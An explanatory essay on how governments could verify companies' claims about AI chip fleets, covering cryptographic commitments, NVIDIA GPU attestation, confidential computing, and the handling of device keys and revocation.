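# Verifying claims about AI chips with signed attestations and blockchains

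## What has to be proved about AI chips, and to whom

Companies train and run the largest AI models on AI chips, which are processors, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs), that carry out huge numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. "Compute" is the common word for the processing power these chips supply. Compute governance means regulating AI through that supply, for instance by recording who holds the chips, restricting who may buy them, or attaching legal duties to computations above a certain size.

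Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* why chips are a convenient point of control. A large training run needs buildings and a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Few firms can make advanced chips, so governments can stop buyers from getting them. The number of operations used in training gives a rough measure of what the resulting model may be able to do. Other resources would work less well. Electricity has too many other uses, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and data and algorithms take up too little space.

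Existing rules rely on figures that the regulated companies supply themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), a number the developer reports. The developer must then give them risk assessments and incident reports. An American executive order of October 2023 imposed reporting duties on large training runs and large clusters of chips, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. Britain relies on voluntary testing agreements. Ansari found no independent technical check on reported compute in any of the three jurisdictions. US export controls on advanced chips govern the sale but give officials no way to see where a chip goes afterwards or what it does there.

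### Five claims about 100,000 chips

Suppose a company tells a foreign government that it has 100,000 AI chips. It hands over a list of each chip's serial number, owner, data centre and hall, together with a log of the jobs the chips ran over the past three months. Baker and colleagues call such self-reported information a declaration. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100 during training, the fleet would pass the EU's threshold in about three days.

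Before it can rely on the declaration, the government has to accept five separate claims.

| Claim | What the government must believe | A lie that the list alone would not expose |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The chip is genuine and of the stated model | Software imitates a chip, or an old chip carries a newer one's number |
| Ownership | The named party owns the chip | The company has borrowed chips to pad its list, or holds its own through a front |
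| Location | The chip is in the named hall | The company has resold the chip abroad and kept its number on the list |
| Work | The chip ran the logged job | The log describes a training run as a weather simulation |
| Completeness | No relevant chip or computation is missing | Another 5,000 chips run in an unlisted building, or listed chips run unlogged jobs at night |

The claims call for different kinds of evidence. A chip that holds a secret key can help to prove that it is genuine. No measurement of the chip can establish who owns it, because ownership is a legal relation and a stolen chip computes as well as a purchased one. Completeness is harder still to prove, because it concerns chips that are not on the list. All 100,000 entries may be true while 5,000 more chips run elsewhere, and at the speed assumed above, those chips would pass the EU's threshold in 58 days. Baker and colleagues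 count work as "large-scale" when it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, so an omission of 5 per cent is enough to matter.

Their own scheme divides the task similarly, first checking that declarations of work are true, then ruling out undeclared work on known or hidden clusters. It also tests whether honestly declared work obeys the rules, which none of the five claims covers. For example, a company might openly log the deployment of a model that lacked a required approval and hope that nobody notices. Someone would have to examine the model or its paperwork to catch this, and the examination is worth little unless the records are true.

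A cheat needs only one gap. Baker and colleagues therefore put the chance of detecting a violation at roughly that of the weakest check:

P(detection) ≈ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Here pᵢ is the chance that check i catches a violation of the kind it tests for. If the government would catch a false location 95 times in 100 but an unlisted building only 30 times in 100, a company planning to cheat would choose the unlisted building, and spending more on location checks would add almost no protection. The formula is approximate because small violations can add up. For example, a company could combine 2,500 unlisted chips with an equivalent amount of unlogged time on listed ones. Baker and colleagues suggest setting a lower threshold for each check to allow for this.

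### Provers, verifiers and covert adversaries

In computer security terms, the company is the prover, the party that owns or runs the chips and makes the claim. The foreign government is the verifier, the party that the prover must convince. A prover can also be a state that answers for the firms on its territory. A verifier can also be a regulator, an auditor or an international body. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear declarations as a third party, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly.

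A prover that breaks the rules openly poses a problem of enforcement rather than detection. The harder case is a covert adversary, which will cheat only if it expects to keep looking compliant. Because it wants to look compliant, it cannot simply turn inspectors away. Baker and colleagues note that the verifier can presume that a refusal hides a violation. A covert adversary also has reason to avoid tampering that leaves traces. On related grounds, Ansari argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident rather than try to make it impossible.

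The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on what the prover stands to gain and lose. Let G be what the prover gains by cheating unnoticed, L what it loses if caught, and p the chance of detection. The prover benefits on average from cheating when (1 − p)G > pL, or equivalently when p < G/(G + L). To deter cheating, p must therefore exceed 10 per cent if L is nine times G, and 50 per cent if L and G are equal. L is the least dependable term, because penalties between states range from sanctions to cheating in return, and an ambiguous finding may lead only to a request for clarification.

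How hard these claims are to verify depends on who is checking them. A domestic regulator has the easiest job because it can demand invoices, enter buildings and fine the company, and it can often trust the chip's manufacturer. Cloud companies already log chip-hours and power draw to bill their customers, but Ansari notes that each provider's records cover only its own chips and omit those that firms run on their own premises.

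An exporter checking a buyer has fewer powers, since the chips are in someone else's jurisdiction, but it has a narrower question to answer, which is whether the chip is still with the approved customer in the approved country. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is aimed at this case. According to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), the draft would accept facility inspections, written assurances from companies, or "pings", signals that help to establish where a chip is. These are far from equal, since a written assurance is self-reporting again. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a House committee's text requires only "periodic" audits, so an owner could move chips out before the auditors arrive. That seems right, at least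 for audits whose dates the owner can guess.

Proving claims is hardest between rival states, because each may want all five proved and neither has much reason to trust chips that the other designed or has handled. The state providing the proof also risks exposing secrets, since a record of what its chips did can contain algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which a competitor would like to steal. Baker and colleagues consider lists of data centres less sensitive, and note that the two superpowers told each other where their nuclear bases were. According to Ansari's survey of the available technology, the mechanisms that treaty verification needs most are also the least mature.

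No law or agreement in force in December 2026 appears to require proof of this kind. The Chip Security Act comes closest. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had cleared it for the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about risks, but they announced no checks on chips. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

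### Hashes, commitments, signatures and certificates

Much of the evidence for the five claims consists of records, and four cryptographic tools let a verifier check a record without trusting whoever stored it.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. For example, a record in the company's list might contain only the number of the hall where one chip sits. If that record is the single character 1, its SHA-256 hash begins 6b86b273. If the company later changes the record to 2, the new hash begins d4735e3a. If the government kept the first hash, it can detect the change by hashing the record the company now shows it and comparing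 the two hashes.

The check works only if the company cannot replace the old hash along with the old record. This is one reason to keep hashes in a ledger, an append-only record that reveals tampering. Even with a ledger, the check cannot detect a record that was false when it was hashed. If the chip was never in hall 1, a record placing it there will still match its hash.

Hashing alone does not keep the hall number secret, either. A government that holds only the string beginning 6b86b273 can hash 1, 2, 3 and so on until one of them matches, and here it succeeds at the first try. A commitment closes this gap. The company picks a long random number r, joins it to the record m, and hands over

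c = H(r ‖ m)

where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". Guessing the hall number no longer helps, because the government would have to guess r as well. When the time comes to check, the company reveals r and m, and the government recomputes c. The company cannot now produce a different m, since it would need a second pair of values with the same hash; for SHA-256 the best known general method of finding any such pair takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts, far beyond any computer. So the company could commit to all 100,000 lines today, disclose none of them, and later open only the lines that the government picks.

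Neither tool shows who wrote a record, so the company also needs a digital signature, which uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a record, the signer's software combines the private key with the record's hash to produce a signature s. The verifier then runs a test on the record, s and the public key, which succeeds only if the matching private key produced s for that exact record. Changing "hall 1" to "hall 2" in the record changes the hash, so the old signature fails the test. A successful test shows the verifier that someone with access to the private key signed this text. The text may still be false, and anyone who steals a copy of the key can also produce valid signatures.

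The verifier also needs to know whose public key it is. An issuer that the verifier already trusts, such as the chip's manufacturer, can sign a certificate stating that a given public key belongs to the chip with a given serial number. The government can then obtain the manufacturer's key once by a safe route and use it to check 100,000 certificates, rather than obtaining 100,000 public keys that way. This relies on the manufacturer to be honest and to protect its own private key, which a domestic regulator may take for granted but a rival state probably will not. An attestation is a message that describes the chip's own identity and state, signed with a certified key held inside the chip.

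## How a chip signs a statement about itself

NVIDIA built attestation into its data-centre GPUs mainly for customers who run sensitive work on other people's servers and want to check what is inside them without trusting the operator. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed how attestation works on the H100, a Hopper-generation chip. NVIDIA publishes few details, so they modified the one open-source component, the kernel driver through which the operating system controls the GPU, and observed what passed through it. They filled the remaining gaps with information from patents and talks, and with guesses labelled as such. A government could use much the same attestation procedure to check one H100 on the company's list of 100,000 chips.

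### Keys, secure boot and measurements

The procedure depends on a private key that NVIDIA burns into microscopic fuses in the GPU's silicon at the factory. Each GPU gets a different key, and NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host computer never have access to the private key. This key and the unchangeable code that the GPU runs first at power-on make up the root of trust. Anyone who extracted the key could pass every check described below.

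When the operator turns the server on, the GPU goes through a secure boot, in which each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the next stage's firmware before running it. On the H100, this sequence involves three small processors, separate from the ones that do the AI arithmetic. The Foundation Security Processor starts first, running permanent code that checks its firmware. On some boards, a separate controller made by Microchip also checks that firmware. The Foundation Security Processor then checks the opening code of the GPU System Processor, and that code checks and loads the rest of the GPU System Processor's firmware. The GPU System Processor then starts the Secure Processor. Gu and colleagues could not observe this step and assume that it also involves a signature check. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks any change to it until the next reset, according to *NVIDIA Secure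 AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

Secure boot keeps the company from loading firmware that NVIDIA has not signed, but it does not block an old signed version with a known flaw or show an outsider which security settings the owner chose. The GPU therefore also takes measurements, which are hashes of its firmware components and configuration. It derives a second key pair, the attestation key, from some of these measurements and uses the device key to sign a certificate for it. The attestation key then signs the reports. A GPU that starts up with different measured code or fuse settings should therefore have a different attestation key.

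### One attestation from start to finish

The exchange needs software to check the GPU's messages. A cloud customer would normally run this software in a protected part of the rented server. A government cannot rely on software that the company runs, so it would run the checks on its own computers and have the server forward the messages to them. The steps are as follows.

1. The government's software obtains a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for its attestation key and its device key. The driver supplies three more, for the NVIDIA unit that certified the device, for the GPU model and for NVIDIA's root key. The software discards the root certificate it received and uses its own copy, since a doctored driver could supply a false root with a false chain beneath it. It then checks each signature in the chain.

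2. The software asks NVIDIA's online status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. The request carries a random number that the answer must repeat, so the company cannot play back a favourable answer from last year.

3. The government draws a nonce, a fresh random number of 256 bits, and sends it to the server. The driver passes it to the GPU, which puts it into a report and signs the report.

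4. The software tests the signature with the public key from the attestation certificate and confirms that the report contains the right nonce.

5. The software reads the firmware and driver versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's reference integrity manifests for those versions. These are signed files that list the permitted hashes. It checks the signatures on the files and compares the hashes with those in the report.

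In simplified form, the signature in the third step is

s = Sign(k, n ‖ M₁ ‖ M₂ ‖ … ‖ M₆₄ ‖ v)

where k is the private attestation key, n is the nonce, M₁ to M₆₄ are the measurement records and v is a block of data identifying the firmware and driver. Each record holds a hash, its size and a code for the kind of measurement. The report passes the fifth step only if every Mᵢ that NVIDIA's files cover matches one of the values they allow. The nonce fixes the time. The company could not have had the GPU sign this report last month and then sold the chip, because nobody knew n last month.

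When all the checks succeed, the user can switch the GPU to its ready state, which lets it accept programs. This safeguard is useful to a cloud customer because no data reaches an unchecked GPU. It gives little protection to a government inspecting a company, because the user who switches the GPU to ready works for that company.

### Who vouches for what

RFC 9334, the internet standard for remote attestation, names the parties in such an exchange. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's hardware. The verifier, which may be a program or an online service, appraises the evidence, and the relying party acts on the outcome. This meaning of "verifier" is narrower than the one in the policy literature. A government is always a relying party here, and it is also a verifier in the standard's sense if it runs the five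 steps itself.

NVIDIA fills several of these roles. It endorses each GPU by certifying its key, publishes the reference values that define good firmware, and runs the revocation service that reports withdrawn certificates. Its Remote Attestation Service will also appraise the evidence on request. A government that relied on NVIDIA for all four could appraise the evidence itself instead, but it would still depend on NVIDIA for the other three.

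The GPU's report also doesn't cover most of the server. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported that attestation still passed after he loaded a modified kernel driver. According to the reply, the "driver" measurements cover firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver itself. The driver negotiates the keys that protect data on its way to the GPU, so a modified driver could leak them.

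Evidence from the CPU can fill this gap. Recent server CPUs from Intel and AMD can run a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts and keeps out of the operator's reach. The CPU can sign its own report on the software this virtual machine started with. The report can also cover the GPU driver if the owner has set up the machine to include it.

Intel (2026) documents a service called Trust Authority that combines the two kinds of evidence. A program in the virtual machine collects reports from the CPU and the GPU and sends both to Intel. Intel checks the CPU's report and forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA, which returns a signed result. Intel then checks NVIDIA's certificate and includes that result in a larger one, which Intel signs. Each request can cover up to eight GPUs, so the company's 100,000 chips would take at least 12,500 requests.

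Intel's signature adds no independent check of the GPU. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel issues no combined result. Intel also offers a version that checks the GPU's report locally, but it still needs reference values and revocation data from NVIDIA.

### What the result contains

The raw report consists mostly of hashes. The checking software or service produces a readable result from it, and NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists every field in that result. The examples below come from a sample that Intel published for a server with Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper.

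| Subject | Fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unique number of the GPU, hardware model, number of the firmware's maker | Model GB100, maker 5703 |
| Freshness | The nonce, and whether the report's nonce matches it | Match: true |
| Certificates | Expiry date, validity and revocation status for the report's chain and for those of the two reference files | Status: good |
| Firmware | Versions of the driver and of the GPU's built-in firmware, checks on the reference files, outcome of the hash comparison | Driver 590.48.01, comparison: success |
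| Settings | Whether secure boot is on and debugging is off | Secure boot: true, debugging: disabled |
| Wiring (optional) | Links from the GPU to the switches that connect it with its neighbours | Absent from the sample |
| Outcome | Issuer, subject, warnings and an overall pass or fail | Overall result: true |

In the sample, the GPU's certificate chain expires on 31 December 9999, so NVIDIA can withdraw trust from a chip only by revoking a certificate. This matters for long-lived agreements, because a government that skips the revocation check would go on accepting the chip indefinitely.

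A pass shows that a GPU with a key certified by NVIDIA signed the report after the government chose the nonce, and that the GPU was then running firmware on NVIDIA's list with the stated settings. This mostly establishes the claim of authenticity, since an old chip cannot pass for a newer one and software cannot imitate an H100 without a stolen key. Each GPU's unique number also prevents double counting. If 100,000 reports carry 100,000 different numbers, the company had access to at least that many genuine GPUs. It may have had access to more, since a GPU sends a report only when one is requested.

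The report has no field for the GPU's owner or location. A company that borrows 5,000 GPUs for the week of the audit will therefore get 5,000 passes. The nonce doesn't establish location either, because a server in the declared hall could forward it over the internet to a GPU abroad and return that GPU's genuine report. The only trace would be a slightly longer delay, which some proposals for checking location try to measure.

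The GPU's measurements cover its firmware and configuration but not the program it runs, so a training run and a weather simulation produce the same hashes. The CPU's report can identify the software that a virtual machine started with, and signed records of work build on this, but the report alone does not show what that software did afterwards.

The remaining problem is that reports leave gaps in time. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup. The GPU cannot change its firmware without a reset, so a report also shows which firmware it has run since the last reset. But no field gives the time of that reset, which could have been a minute or a month earlier. The owner can also restart the GPU with older firmware or different settings as soon as the government receives the report. More frequent requests would narrow these gaps, but even hourly reports would contain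 no information about the program the GPU runs.

### Confidential computing on GPUs

The main commercial use of attestation is confidential computing. Companies have long encrypted data on disks and in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it. In confidential computing, the processor does this work inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Attestation lets the customer confirm that this protection is on before sending data or model weights.

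With NVIDIA's GPUs, the protected area consists of a confidential virtual machine on the CPU and a protected region of GPU memory. That region can take up about 90 per cent of the GPU's memory, and a firewall blocks the host computer from reading it. At startup, the driver and the GPU agree on secret keys, which are used to encrypt data that passes between the two parts through ordinary, readable memory. Newer CPUs and Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the link directly, so the data doesn't need to go through that memory.

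Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4,194,304 positions in the part of an H100's address space that contains its control registers. In normal mode, 7.94 per cent of the positions returned data. In confidential mode, the share fell to 0.02 per cent, or 1,042 positions, and almost all the rest returned zero. The firewall evidently works, but NVIDIA has not published what the 1,042 exposed positions do. The researchers also found that some messages between the driver and the GPU have unencrypted headers, which an operator could use to infer the type of command.

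NVIDIA states in its white paper that the protection does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. It does not encrypt the memory inside the GPU's package, because it considers an attack that opens the package impractical. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud company with a reputation to lose, but much weaker for a state that owns the chips and can have a laboratory work on them.

Confidential computing can make verification harder for a government. NVIDIA designed it to shield a customer from an operator, but a company that trains models on its own chips is both. Confidential mode then hides the company's program, which could be a secret training run, from an inspector with full access to the host computer. It also switches off the GPU's performance counters, since they could reveal what the customer is doing. One proposal that Ansari surveys would adapt those counters to measure how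 much computation a chip has done. Confidential computing helps a verifier only if the protected area runs code that the verifier has examined and can recognise by its measurement in the CPU's report.

### How many GPUs one environment can cover

Nertney and Mandakolathur's August 2025 white paper describes a mode for Hopper servers that places all eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA had made this mode generally available for an earlier driver series. In this mode, data moves unencrypted over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, so someone with access to those links could read or alter it. Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy states that GPU confidential computing does not yet support workloads on several GPUs, and calls this its central limitation for AI governance. That claim rests on a 2024 paper by Petrie and colleagues and was out of date by the time Ansari repeated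 it.

Blackwell closes this gap, although support arrived later than the white paper suggests. The paper lists encrypted NVLink for up to eight Blackwell GPUs among the modes that NVIDIA "currently supports", but NVIDIA's release notes from that same month allowed only one B200, a Blackwell GPU, per virtual machine. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later confirmed that servers with eight B200s worked in this mode with a newer driver. NVIDIA's July 2026 article on performance lists encrypted operation across up to eight GPUs for both the B200 and the B300.

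The next generation, Rubin, extends the protected area from a server to a rack. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin NVL72 joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one security domain. The company announced the rack in January 2026, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reported that partners would start offering it in the second half of the year.

Part of Ansari's conclusion still holds after the correction. The largest training runs use many thousands of GPUs. Dividing the company's 100,000 chips into protected environments of eight would create 12,500 environments, and using racks of 72 would still create almost 1,400. NVIDIA describes protected environments only up to the size of a server or a rack. To attest a whole training run, someone would have to encrypt the traffic between racks and link all the separate reports to one job.

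Support also varies between products. A reply in NVIDIA's forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10* confirms that the small GB10 chip lacks confidential computing, although it is a Blackwell chip. NVIDIA launched a version of confidential computing called Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets AI developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers that belong to someone else, without a virtual machine for each customer.

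Confidential mode appears to slow inference (running a finished model) only modestly. NVIDIA tested a model with 397 billion parameters on B300 GPUs under 14 combinations of text length and number of simultaneous requests. Confidential mode cut the output per GPU by 1.0 to 7.5 per cent, with an average of 3.9 per cent. NVIDIA advertises "up to" 98 per cent of normal performance, but only two of the 14 settings reached that level. Most of the loss comes from the extra work of securely submitting each task to the GPU, so small tasks lose a larger share of their speed than large ones.

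These figures come from the vendor, which had tuned the software first, and they do not cover training. Training across many GPUs exchanges far more data between chips, and the links between servers would need encryption too, so the inference figures are a poor guide to training overhead. Attestation itself adds almost no overhead if it happens only at startup.

### Open designs and other makers' chips

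A rival state can object that it cannot see how NVIDIA's root of trust works. Even Gu and colleagues could not establish which processor in the H100 produces the signed report. NVIDIA's patents suggest it is the Secure Processor, while a talk by NVIDIA engineers suggests it is the Foundation Security Processor. This does not matter to a customer who trusts NVIDIA, but a state looking for a backdoor would want to examine the processor that produces the report first.

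Two open-source projects each publish the design of a root of trust. OpenTitan, which Google and partners launched in 2019 and the non-profit lowRISC coordinates, began as a complete security chip that can sit on a circuit board beside the main processor. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced in 2022, is a block that a manufacturer builds into a larger chip such as a CPU or GPU. Caliptra's placement is better for attesting an AI chip, because a separate chip on the board gets information about the AI chip only through the wires between them.

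Caliptra also documents how it derives its keys. It follows a published scheme known as DICE, which at each stage of startup computes

secretᵢ₊₁ = KDF(secretᵢ, H(codeᵢ₊₁))

KDF is a key derivation function, a one-way calculation that turns its inputs into a new secret, and H is the hash function. The first secret is unique to the chip. If the owner changes the code at any stage, every later secret and the keys derived from it change, so the chip can no longer sign with the key that belonged to the approved code. The H100's attestation key seems to work on a similar principle, but with Caliptra an outsider can confirm this by reading the circuit description and the firmware.

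Publishing a chip's design does not prove that the factory followed it, or determine who certifies the device key and who may sign new firmware. An owner also cannot add Caliptra to a finished GPU. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie and colleagues to put a separate "guarantee processor", based on OpenTitan or Caliptra, inside a tamper-proof enclosure with each AI chip. Its proponents expect strong physical security to take several years. NVIDIA helped to found Caliptra, but the H100 procedure relies on NVIDIA's own closed design.

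Evidence for AI chips from other makers is patchier. Gu and colleagues cite research on confidential computing for two other kinds of AI processor, including the IPU, a chip from the British company Graphcore. An iPhone sends data to the servers of Apple's Private Cloud Compute only after they attest to their software. Apple first built that service on its own chips, but NVIDIA has announced that its GPUs will help expand it on Google Cloud. Google says that its Private AI Compute service, which runs on its TPU chips, also uses remote attestation. Both services use attestation to assure users about the software that will handle their requests, not to prove to a government how many chips a company holds.

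It is less certain whether AMD's Instinct, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend chips can sign reports about themselves. A signed report from the server's CPU does not settle this, because the accelerator in the same server may have no key of its own. A government would need a signed report from the accelerator itself, with a certificate chain that it can check. Until a maker can supply one, a verifier would have to identify that maker's chips by inspection and paperwork, and a company with something to hide would have a reason to buy them.

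## Who makes, holds and revokes the keys

A signed report can be trusted only if the keys behind it stay secret. A company that copied a GPU's private key could move the real GPU to secret training work while software on an ordinary computer answered the government in its place. A thief with a copy of the vendor's certificate key could certify GPUs that don't exist.

### From the factory to the scrapyard

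In a finished H100, only one small security processor can read the device key in the fuses, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). The paper draws on NVIDIA's patents for this claim and reports the same H100 experiments as Gu and colleagues. The key is more exposed at the factory. If a machine outside the chip generates the key and burns it into the fuses, whoever runs that machine could keep a copy. No later test of the chip would reveal the copying, because a copied key produces valid signatures just as the original does.

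In some designs, the device generates its own key pair. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes a security controller that derives its key pairs from secrets held in the hardware and from measurements of its firmware. The controller then sends Graphcore a certificate request containing a public key, so the private keys never have to leave the device. The hardware secret must still be generated in the device or installed from outside.

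A physical unclonable function (PUF) could supply that secret without anyone writing it into the chip. One common type uses memory cells that settle at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, depending on tiny manufacturing variations. Each chip has its own pattern, which mostly repeats at every startup. A key must repeat exactly, and if each bit had a 5 per cent chance of reading wrongly, a 256-bit key would come out intact about twice in a million startups. The chip therefore uses error-correction data stored at the factory to recover the original reading at each startup, then hashes the result into a key.

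The name "physical unclonable function" (PUF) is slightly misleading, because anyone who reads out a chip's pattern of random manufacturing variations at the factory can copy the number it yields, even though nobody can reproduce the pattern itself in another chip. Ansari mentions PUFs as a possible way to identify chips in a registry, and notes that their security and feasibility need more research.

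The vendor then certifies the public key. For the switch trays in its systems, NVIDIA keeps a root key in a central service, an intermediate key at headquarters and a separate signing authority for each manufacturing facility. The GPU's certificate chain also includes a "provisioner", which suggests a similar arrangement for GPUs. A thief who copied a factory's signing key could pass off a key pair made in software as a genuine device. NVIDIA could do the same by choice or under government orders, and it could block an honest owner by refusing a certificate.

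Once the chip is in service, the company running the server cannot forge the chip's signature without the key. It can stop the chip from responding by dropping the government's request or unplugging the machine, so the government should count repeated non-responses as a failed check. The holder of the firmware-signing key can put new code on the chip, since secure boot accepts any code with the right signature. A verifier should still notice that the new code's hash is missing from the reference files. Those files have their own certificate chain, so an outside thief would need to steal two keys, but NVIDIA already holds both.

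If a key leaks, the vendor has to revoke its certificate. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service that returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown" for each certificate. The sample response is valid for 24 hours and the sample command omits the optional nonce, so a verifier who copied that command could accept a "good" response for up to a day after NVIDIA had revoked the certificate. Blocking the service harms honest owners. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists a failed status query among the errors for which its remote service returns an empty result, so a sound chip cannot pass while the query fails.

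Scrapping a chip does not end its certificate, which may not expire until the year 9999. A company that reported 1,000 GPUs as destroyed could keep running them elsewhere, or extract their keys in a laboratory. The government could collect a final report from each chip, watch the chip's destruction and have NVIDIA revoke its certificate. The government would need to keep the chip's public key, because someone may want to check its old reports years later.

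### What a lost or stolen key does

| Key | Holder | If someone copies it | If the only copy is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device key | One chip | Software can pose as that chip | The chip can no longer report, and its owner needs an inspection to account for it |
| Vendor's root certificate key | The vendor | The thief can certify any number of imaginary chips | Old certificates still work and factories can go on certifying chips, but the vendor needs a new root before it can replace or add the intermediate keys directly below it |
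| Firmware-signing key | The vendor | The thief can write code that every chip of the model accepts | Chips keep running but receive no more security fixes |
| Ledger member's key | Each organisation that keeps the ledger | The thief can approve entries in that member's name | The member cannot approve entries until the others accept a new key |

A ledger member's key is the easiest to replace because it is stored on a computer rather than in a chip. If it is stolen, the damage depends on how many members must sign an entry. Firmware-signing keys are harder to replace because a chip usually holds the matching public key, or a hash of it, in permanent memory. The root certificate key is the most valuable to a cheat, who could use it to make 5,000 nonexistent chips pass verification. Doing the same with device keys would require stealing 5,000 of them.

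### Dependence on one vendor in one country

A government that runs the checking software itself still needs NVIDIA's cloud services for reference values and revocation data, as NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows. The certificate that signs the revocation responses lists the United States as its country, and the US government could order NVIDIA to change the data those services return.

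The way the United States could abuse NVIDIA's control of the keys depends on which side is proving its claims. If a Chinese company had to account for its NVIDIA chips to the United States, the United States could order NVIDIA to revoke the certificates of genuine chips, which would make the company look like it was cheating. If an American company had to account for its chips to China, the United States could order NVIDIA to certify keys that exist only in software. The second abuse would be harder to expose because a false certificate looks like any other, while a false revocation leaves a signed answer that the company can show to others.

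A verifier can depend less on NVIDIA's reference service by saving copies of its files. A wiki page of the IETF, which sets internet standards, describes the service as public and shows how to download a file and check who signed it. A saved file stays useful for as long as the firmware version it covers is in use, but a saved revocation answer goes out of date because it can't cover a key that leaks later.

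This is a problem for air-gapped sites, which keep their computers off the internet for security. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product for such sites, Trust Outpost, which stores reference values and revocation data on the premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. If a site updated its store once a week, a stolen key could keep working there for about a week after revocation. The company under inspection would also control the store.

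A foreign inspector could avoid the store by carrying a nonce into the site, carrying the signed report out, and checking it on a connected computer. But this would loosen the time limit. If the trip takes six hours, the company has six hours to fetch the signature from a GPU somewhere else.

### A device key leaks in month six

Suppose the government requests a report from every chip on the first day of each month. On 15 June, someone copies the device key of one GPU. Investigators discover the leak on 10 September, and NVIDIA revokes the certificate the same day.

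The government received the reports for January to June before the leak, each with a fresh nonce, so it can still trust its own copies. Another state has less reason to trust them, because by late June the thief could have taken January's nonce and signed a different "January" report, and the signature would not show the later date. A record that fixed the original report's hash before 15 June would show which report was the original, and a ledger could provide such a record. The reports for July to September are no longer credible on their own, because either the chip or the thief could have signed them. From October the checking software rejects the chip.

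Investigators may not know when the leak happened. If they can establish only that it was before 10 September, even the government's own copy from January is in doubt. After revocation, software that checks old reports against today's status will reject good and bad reports alike, January's as well as August's, so the government should store each report together with the status answer it received at the time.

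A covert adversary might leak a key on purpose so that, if an old report contradicted its claims, it could say a thief had signed the report. An agreement could discourage this by holding owners responsible for reports signed before they announced a leak, but an honest owner whose key was stolen would then be responsible for reports the thief signed.

If a single device certificate is revoked, the company's other 99,999 GPUs still pass attestation. But if the thief used a flaw shared by every H100, other keys may have leaked unnoticed. NVIDIA could then revoke the certificate for the whole H100 model, which sits above the device certificates in the chain. Every H100 would then fail attestation, including those whose owners had done nothing wrong.

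When a device certificate is revoked, NVIDIA recommends that users stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. The owner cannot write a new key into the old chip's fuses. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, replacing 100,000 GPUs would cost $3 billion. The old chips would still compute normally, so an owner who doesn't have to provide attestations could ignore the revocation, but one bound by a treaty would need new hardware or years of inspections.

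If the flaw lies in firmware and no keys have leaked, NVIDIA can take the milder step of revoking the reference file for that firmware version, and owners can install another version. NVIDIA's result format also allows a certificate to be marked as on hold, with a warning to the verifier. This would give investigators time before they declared a whole chip model untrustworthy.

### Several certifying authorities

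A second authority can certify a chip's key alongside the vendor. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes data-centre designs, has drafted a specification for this, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom. Inspections could use the same procedure.

1. The government asks the chip for a certificate request for one of its keys, and includes a nonce.
2. The chip returns the public key, together with a list of the inputs from which it derived the key. It signs the package with a key that the vendor has already certified.
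3. The government checks the vendor's certificate, and ideally the chip itself. It then issues its own certificate and loads it into a slot in the chip.
4. In later attestations, the government asks for the chain in that slot and checks it against its own root key.

The government has to trust the vendor's certificates only on the day it issues its own. A thief who later stole the vendor's root key could forge vendor certificates for chips that don't exist, but those chips would lack the government's certificate. The government could also count the chips it had certified and revoke their certificates itself.

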